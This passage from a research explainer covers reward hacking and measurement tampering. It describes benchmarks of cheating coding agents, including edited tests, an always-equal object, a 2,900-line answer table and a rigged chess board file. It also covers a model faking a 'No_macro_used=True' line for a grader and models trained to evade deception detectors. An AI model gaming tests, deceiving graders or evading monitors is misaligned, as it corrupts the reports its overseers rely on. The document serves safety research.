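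Other benchmarks give different figures. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tracks how often models take various shortcuts in its CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest probability of cheating, at 11 per cent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 per cent. Grok reached 78 per cent. OpenAI's models took the first four places in Gray Swan's ranking, but any that CheatBench included must have scored at least 39 per cent. The two benchmarks may have tested different versions of the models, but a model's rate also depends heavily on which shortcuts a benchmark offers.

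The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents chains of tasks in which they can skip a verification step, infer an answer from nearby data or tamper with the scoring. Among 13 models, exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a DeepSeek model.

Cheating rates also depend on the denominator. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts cheats as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, not of all attempts. Suppose one model passes the tests in 100 of 1,000 attempts, 50 of them by cheating, and another passes in 800 of 1,000, 80 of them by cheating. The first model cheats in 5 per cent of all attempts and the second in 8 per cent, but cheats make up 50 per cent of the first model's passing solutions and 10 per cent of the second's.

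Most counts of cheating probably miss some cases. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts behaviour as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model to look for cheating in the records of each run, and treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss some.

### Adding tests

Like a new sensor, an added test helps only if it separates working programs from broken ones that previously had the same results.

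Zhang tested the effect of using more tests. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and an extended version adds about 105 more. Zhang trained one copy of a small model on the original tests and another on the extra tests, using the same 250 exercises and 400 training steps for both, and repeated the experiment five times.

The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, and using 34 times as many tests removed that inflation. Yet on new exercises, the model trained on the larger set of tests passed only 0.2 points more often, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.4 to 0.7.

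Training did not make the undeserved passes more common. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and their share stayed level even in a run twice as long. In the drawer experiment, by contrast, wrong-drawer failures rose sharply. Zhang's result may not hold for larger models or longer training.

Zhang also audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 48 per cent were wrong. A program can fail because the test is faulty, so a stricter suite may reject correct programs, just as a sensor can miss real grasps.

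The wrong programs still matter because a weak test suite accepts the same ones every time, so it rewards the model whenever it writes one of them. Random errors in the reward, by contrast, largely average out, and earlier research found that training tolerates them at rates of up to 15 per cent. Zhang predicted where gaps in the tests would matter by sampling 16 solutions per exercise before training and checking which passed only the original tests. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the undeserved reward during training.

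*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) similarly recommends that designers test a verifier on many unusual inputs before training and compare a looser version with a stricter one, then inspect the cases where the two disagree.

The content of the extra tests matters more than their number. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests checked combinations of those features that the written specification required. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in a single query.

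Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces could not work together.

In the most extreme case, an agent was supposed to write a compiler, which translates any C program into machine instructions. Instead, it used an existing compiler to work out the answers for the test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it chose the table. Even without any training at this point,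 selecting the best-scoring version was enough optimisation pressure to replace a partly working compiler with the table.

Zhao and colleagues then added visible tests that combined features and kept the hidden tests the same. On the database task, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. They suggest that richer tests help when an agent could do the work but had no signal to guide it, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

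A gap between the two scores means the reward overstates the result, but it is not always gaming in the usual sense. *Countdown-Code* notes that a solution can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an honest mistake. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like the table were rare and that failures to combine features were much more common. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also suggests that part of the gap comes from lack of skill.

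### A different kind of check

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, changed the kind of check rather than the number of checks. Their models received descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and had to find a rule such as "trains with a red car go east". The usual verifier checks only whether the rule gives each train the right direction. A model can pass by listing each train's direction: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on.

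The stricter verifier renames the trains and cars before checking. A real rule still works because the red cars are still red, but the list fails because it uses names that no longer exist.

Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, one with each verifier. With the usual verifier, the reward and the score on the stricter check diverged midway through training, and the gap kept growing. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is the software experiment closest to the comparison that has yet to be done with robots.

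The stricter verifier both supplied the reward and measured the cheating, so the experiment could not detect any trick that also fools that verifier. One possible trick is a "rule" that identifies each train by its own combination of colours and shapes. Such a rule still lists the trains one by one, but renaming them would not affect it.

Among finished models, GPT-5 and others trained with verifiable rewards produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced none. GPT-5 mini used 0 shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high, so both cheating and scores rose with more computation. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list in the form of a rule that named individual cars, which a hurried reader could mistake for a genuine rule.

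If no verifier is reliable enough, designers can check a sample of results more carefully. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls, and uses careful audits of some responses to correct the training. In simple simulated decision problems, this correction reduced cheating and increased correctness.

### Hiding and locking the tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered coding tasks so that a test contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might call for a function to return 2 for some input, while the test passed only if it returned 3. They told agents to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed had cheated. GPT-5, then a leading model, cheated on 76 per cent of one set of tasks based on real software projects, and on 2.9 per cent of a comparable set of short problems.

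The agents used four methods, which fall into two of the kinds of failure described earlier:

| Method | Kind of failure | Do read-only tests prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | Sensor tampering | Yes |
| Returning an object that counts as equal to anything | Sensor tampering | No |
| Counting calls, to give different answers to the same question | Missing information | No |
| Recognising a test's input and returning the answer it expects | Missing information | No |

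Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance on the original tasks. It worked best against models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. OpenAI's models used all four cheating methods, so they could still cheat in other ways.

Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered honest performance, because agents use tests to find their mistakes. The drop in cheating is partly due to the experiment's design, since an agent that cannot see the altered test has little way of knowing that it requires a 3. The result is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary hidden tests, which a broken program may pass by luck or because the model has learned what such tests usually look like, as in the study by Wen and colleagues.

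A reward based only on test results gives an agent no credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, so adding a way to report problems can help more than adding a test. On one set of short problems, stricter instructions to stop and report flawed tests lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. On the software projects, the option to flag a task for a human lowered it from 54 to 9 per cent, though the option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

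A monitor that reads the agent's code or actions is another kind of sensor. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, language-model monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on short problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on software projects. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that an AI judge detected clear cases of cheating well, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

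### Screens and the system behind them

When an evaluator checks a computer-using agent by screenshot, it is again judging from a picture. Suppose an agent has to email an invoice, and the final screenshot shows the words "Message sent". The mail server may have rejected the message after the screenshot was taken (missing information). The agent may have opened a page that merely displays those words (sensor tampering). Or the screenshot may show the wrong address in small print, and the evaluator overlooks it (misjudgement).

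Checking the server's record would settle all three, provided that the check covers the address as well as whether a message was sent. None of the measurements above compares a reward based on screenshots with one based on such records, so they do not show how much cheating checking the records would prevent.

Individual cases show what pictures can miss. The Center for AI Safety noticed that agents doing freelance work could use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. A client who receives only the image sees what they asked for, much as the 2017 evaluators saw a hand that appeared to be holding an object. Asking for the 3D model itself would expose the fake. Dharna and colleagues collected a case in which a system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. This is sensor tampering if a hallucination changes the screen without changing the player's real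 position in the game.

Even a complete inspection of the final state can miss the problem. TIME reported in 2025 on experiments by Palisade Research in which language models played chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. OpenAI's o1-preview, in a losing position, edited the file that recorded where the pieces stood, and Stockfish resigned. Anyone who inspected that file would find a winning position, and would need a record of the moves to discover that no legal game had led to it.

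### Where software differs from robots

A reward based on three tests and a reward based on one camera both score some failures as successes, but designers have more ways to get extra evidence in software. They can record every command an agent runs and every file it changes. They can run the tests on a separate machine from a clean copy, so the agent's edits to its own copy have no effect. They can also save the finished program and write a new test for it a month later. A robot's grasp can't be tested again after the hand opens, and the sensors are in the same room, where the robot may be able to affect them.

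However, a complete record does not make software easy to judge. The whole text of a program is available, but nobody can run it on every possible input, and few people will read an operating system line by line. Anyone who opened the file would have noticed the 2,900-line table, but the database with disconnected features looked like ordinary code, and the fault appeared only when a query combined those features.

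Software also loses its advantage when the goal lies outside the computer. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the value is rising. Bank records would expose the lie. But if the same system ordered a repair to the owner's roof, the records would show only that somebody had sent an invoice and received payment. Checking whether the roof still leaks would take a person or a sensor.

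## Using what the AI system itself knows instead of another sensor

The remedies so far add evidence from outside the AI system, such as another camera, more tests or a person who looks at the roof. A different approach bases the reward on the system's own estimate of the situation, or inferred state, instead of on the observation. A robot that plans its movements has to keep track of where things are, so designers could reward it when its estimate puts the cup in its hand, whatever the camera shows.

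### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace its own observations with any others. They compared four kinds of idealised agent, which respectively seek reward, a fixed goal, accurate predictions and knowledge. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can use the box to set its reward to the maximum, whatever happens in the rest of the world.

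Hibbard restates the argument as a calculation in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it can earn without the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box earns 1 if it exists, so the expected reward is at least P. Not using it earns r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is at most rP + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

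P > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that earns 0.8 by doing its job will use the box once it is more than 83 per cent sure that the box exists. It can become that sure by exploring.

Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeking agent would not consistently choose the box, which cuts off information about the world. Hibbard replies that such agents have very specialised goals, while designers need a solution that works for the goals people actually give AI systems.

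Hibbard's solution is to compute the agent's *utility* (the value it assigns to an outcome) from its model of the environment, which it infers from its past actions and observations. People do something similar. Hibbard, for example, can use his mental model of the house to judge that two dogs out of sight in the kitchen are content. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he adds that watching a film changes a person's model of a make-believe world, not their model of the real one.

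Suppose a robot can try to grasp a cup, which works 30 per cent of the time, or tilt the camera so that the cup appears to be in its hand, which works 90 per cent of the time. A reward based on the picture gives, on average, 0.3 for grasping and 0.9 for tilting the camera. If the robot's model correctly predicts that the cup stays on the table when the camera tilts, a reward based on the predicted state gives 0.3 for grasping and 0 for tilting the camera.

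*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states formally that an agent has no incentive to deceive itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world, and not on any distortion of its observations. Wireheading means taking control of one's own reward signal.

The estimate must account for the robot's past actions, as the full-history reward described earlier does. Otherwise, tilting the camera would make the estimate wrong too.

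The solution also assumes that the utility function is already correct. If the agent learns its goal from evidence, as a robot with a learned reward does, it may be able to influence that evidence. The 2016 paper treats this as a separate problem, in which the agent steers the evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy.

The agent also needs an accurate model. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting themselves. This is a fair reply for gross errors, but a robot's model could be accurate enough to guide its hand to the cup and still be wrong about whether its fingers are gripping it.

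### Locating "held" inside a learned model

Hibbard's agent has a utility function defined over the states of its model. But a designer with a trained neural network has only thousands of unlabelled numbers, and has to find out which of them, if any, represent the robot holding the cup. John Wentworth described this difficulty in a 2020 essay, *The Pointers Problem*.

In Wentworth's example, an AI system tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The pictures probably don't show it, so the person ranks that world about as highly as an otherwise similar one without the genocide, although they would strongly prefer the world without it if they knew.

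People's values concern things in their own model of the world, many of which they never observe directly. According to Wentworth, it may be hard to point an AI system at those things because they may not correspond to anything in the system's model, people may never have estimated them, and the available data may not determine them.

A grasping robot could have all these problems. Its network might represent the force on each fingertip without combining the forces into anything like "held". It might also represent "looks held from the front", because it has learned to predict the front camera's picture.

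A search for the quantity that best matches the evaluators' labels could then find whether the object looks held instead of whether it is held, for the same reason that training could produce a human simulator in the vault scenario.

Researchers have located some concepts inside language models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an Anthropic experiment with the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to produce. When researchers asked a model for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens detected "France", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that internal concept with "China", the model gave China's currency instead. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a version of the lens in *Circuits Updates* that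 finds such intermediate steps more reliably.

These experiments use questions whose answers researchers know. It is harder to check whether a model represents a fact that no evaluator can observe, and designers need the method most for such facts.

### A benchmark for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces test cases that each have a text, several measurements that indicate whether some outcome occurred, and a label that records whether it did. The researchers know the label but hide it from the detection methods. The task is to separate the cases in which every measurement is good into *real positives*, where the outcome occurred, and *fake positives*, where it did not.

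There are four datasets:

- **Diamond in a vault.** Each text is a short computer program in which a robber and a protector act on a list that contains a diamond. The measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code falsifies the shine and the description.
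- **Generated stories.** GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that has to make a certain profit. An auditor checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories the AI plans to forge the website and the records.
- **Text properties.** Each text lists changes to make to a passage if certain conditions are true, such as adding joy, predictions and a reference to a film if the passage contains an example. The measurements check for those three features in the revised passage. Other conditions can produce the same features, so all three may appear when the condition of interest is false.
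- **Function correctness.** The measurements are 5 to 10 tests of a small program. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

In the terms used here, the adding function is a case of missing information, because nothing altered the tests. Roger and colleagues, however, count all four kinds of fake positive as measurement tampering.

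Each dataset has a *trusted* part, with cases simple enough that the measurements are always right, and an *untrusted* part that includes fake positives. In the function correctness dataset, the trusted cases are functions of four lines or fewer. A developer might have similar data if an AI system first learned by imitating people, whose behaviour evaluators understand, and then developed less familiar methods through reinforcement learning.

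### How the detectors work

In most of the methods, researchers first train an existing language model to predict all the measurements, including the false ones. To do that well, the model may need to work out what really happened. The researchers then train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally) as input.

The simplest probe learns from the trusted cases to separate good outcomes from bad ones. The measurements and the truth always agree in those cases, so the probe may learn to detect either one. Roger and colleagues tried several ways to get it to detect the truth.

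*Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to recognize failed tampering. In about 3,000 of the diamond dataset's 20,000 untrusted training cases, some measurements are good and others are bad, so something must have interfered with at least one measurement. The probe learns to distinguish these cases from the 5,000 trusted cases, where the measurements always agree. The researchers then apply it to cases in which every measurement is good, hoping that successful tampering leaves similar traces in the activations.

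*Dirtiness probing* learns to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted ones when both have good measurements. It doesn't need examples of failed tampering, but it works only if fake positives are more unusual than real ones.

*Probing after concept erasure* removes the part of the activations that shows whether all the measurements are good, then trains a probe on what remains, using the trusted cases. All the measurements are good in both real and fake positives, so the removed information cannot distinguish them.

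*Exclusion fine-tuning* changes the training of the language model itself. The researchers train the model to predict whether every measurement will be good, but leave out untrusted cases with a bad measurement. They hope the model will then base this prediction on the true outcome rather than on signs of tampering.

Roger and colleagues score a detector by the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. This avoids the problem in the drawer experiment, where many easy failures hid the reward model's inability to recognise the important ones. As an upper bound, they use a probe trained on the true labels, which a developer would not have.

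| Dataset | How well the model predicted whether all measurements were good (0.5 is chance) | Detection without true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93 | Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | 0.91 | Probing for evidence of tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | 0.75 | Probing for evidence of tampering beat the baselines, but was not close to the ceiling |
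| Function correctness | 0.80 | No method did much better than the simple baselines |

Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about the diamond dataset, writing in one place that no method came close to the ceiling and in another that four almost matched it. On the stories, some probes trained only on trusted cases ranked fake positives above real ones, so what they learned from the simple cases was misleading on the harder ones.

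The two weakest results came from the datasets where the model was worst at predicting the measurements. Those datasets also lack cases in which failed tampering leaves strong evidence behind. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether their methods failed because of these features or because of a flaw that would also matter in practice.

The models were small, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about what today's models represent. The test was also easier than real training in one respect, because the researchers wrote the tampering into fixed datasets and no system was learning to avoid detection.

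### The same readings for a different reason

Roger and colleagues drew on *mechanistic anomaly detection*, a broader idea that Paul Christiano proposed in 2022. The idea is to flag cases where the readings look good for a different internal reason than usual.

Suppose a robot has a camera and a touch sensor, and a network predicts the readings of both. In trusted recordings, both sensors indicate a grasp because the object is between the fingers, so one internal quantity may drive both predictions. If the robot instead tilts the camera and presses its fingertips together, both readings still look good, but the network predicts them from two separate causes. If designers remove the effect of the "object between the fingers" quantity, the predictions should change for a real grasp but not for the fake one. This difference can reveal the fake grasp even if nobody has seen that trick before.

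This needs more than one measurement, because a single yes-or-no reading cannot show whether different readings still share their usual cause. Extra sensors can therefore be useful even if a policy can fool all of them, as long as it fools them in different ways.

The method also requires the network to predict the readings by working out the state. If the network mistakes a pose for a grasp, it will predict good readings for the same reason it does when the grasp is real, so the method will detect nothing unusual.

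The detector can also raise false alarms. If the trusted recordings show only fingertip grasps and the robot learns to scoop the cup into its palm, the readings will be good for a new reason even though the grasp is real. Developers use reinforcement learning partly to discover new methods, so a detector that flags everything new would often flag success. Developers would need to check whether the new reason still depends on the robot holding the cup, which requires some understanding of the network's computation.

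That understanding remains limited. Roger and colleagues' probes detect unusual activations without explaining what caused them. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a 2025 overview of the field, listed 33 papers on working out how networks compute their outputs and 9 on extracting what they know. Two of the main research teams have since moved away from complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Anthropic's team did so in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Mechanistic anomaly detection in its full form is still at the research stage.

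### Turning internal activity into text

Recent work has made more progress on a less ambitious aim: describing a model's internal activity in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out important information scores worse. The method recovers about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

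In one example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program, so anyone who judged the program by that line would have approved it. The descriptions of the model's activations referred to a grader and to the line as a way to mislead it, although the model had written nothing about misleading a grader.

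In another example, a model represented a fact that contradicted its observations. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions and a separate analysis of the model's computation suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool.

The descriptions often include false details. For example, one falsely claimed that a passage about Korean history mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that claims about a passage's general theme are more reliable than specific ones, and that claims which recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. They established this by comparing the descriptions with the text the model had received, but nobody can make that comparison for claims about what a model believes.

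Researchers can test such claims indirectly by changing the activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to give an odd number, but a note in its input indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, turned the edited text back into activations and applied the change to the model. It then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that affected its choice.

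The need for such tools is growing because models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for deployed models on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

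### When this can replace a sensor

Reading a system's activations requires no new hardware and can reveal things that no installed sensor measures. It is useful when the system has information that the evaluator lacks. If the 2017 hand's policy received the positions of the hand and the object, its activations probably distinguished hovering from grasping, but designers could more easily have checked the positions directly. Activations are more valuable when the system has inferred a fact from many pieces of evidence, as a coding agent may do when it recognises that a test is faulty.

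A policy that receives only the front camera's picture and its own motor commands may never have learned to detect whether the fingers press on the cup. Training encourages it to learn this only if doing so increases its reward, and a policy that earns full reward by posing may not need to. A touch sensor supplies this information whether or not the policy represents it.

Designers can also test a touch sensor more easily than a probe. They can put a cup in the hand, see whether the sensor responds, and expect it to respond in much the same way next month. A probe depends on activations that change whenever the developers train the system further, so it may stop working even if nobody intended to defeat it.

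### Training against the reading

If a successful detector were used as part of the reward, training would favour whatever cheating the detector misses, as with any sensor that affects the reward.

Training can also change the activations themselves. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a probe that detects the activation pattern a model uses for the concept "cat". If training penalises that pattern but the concept still helps the model earn reward, the model may learn to represent cats with a different pattern. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study listed by the research organisation FAR.AI, trained models against deception detectors in a realistic coding environment and found two ways the models could learn to evade them.

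A physical sensor gives some protection against this. A policy has to find a movement that produces the right pressure to fool a touch sensor, which may be as hard as grasping the cup, whereas training can fool a probe just by changing how the network represents the pose, and it already adjusts those representations at every step.

FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that detectors that stay reliable when a system is trained against them could help produce honest systems as well as detect dishonest ones. That is a reason to study how detectors fail under such training. Until researchers find detectors that withstand it, developers are safer using detectors only for measurement, like the hidden touch sensor described earlier.
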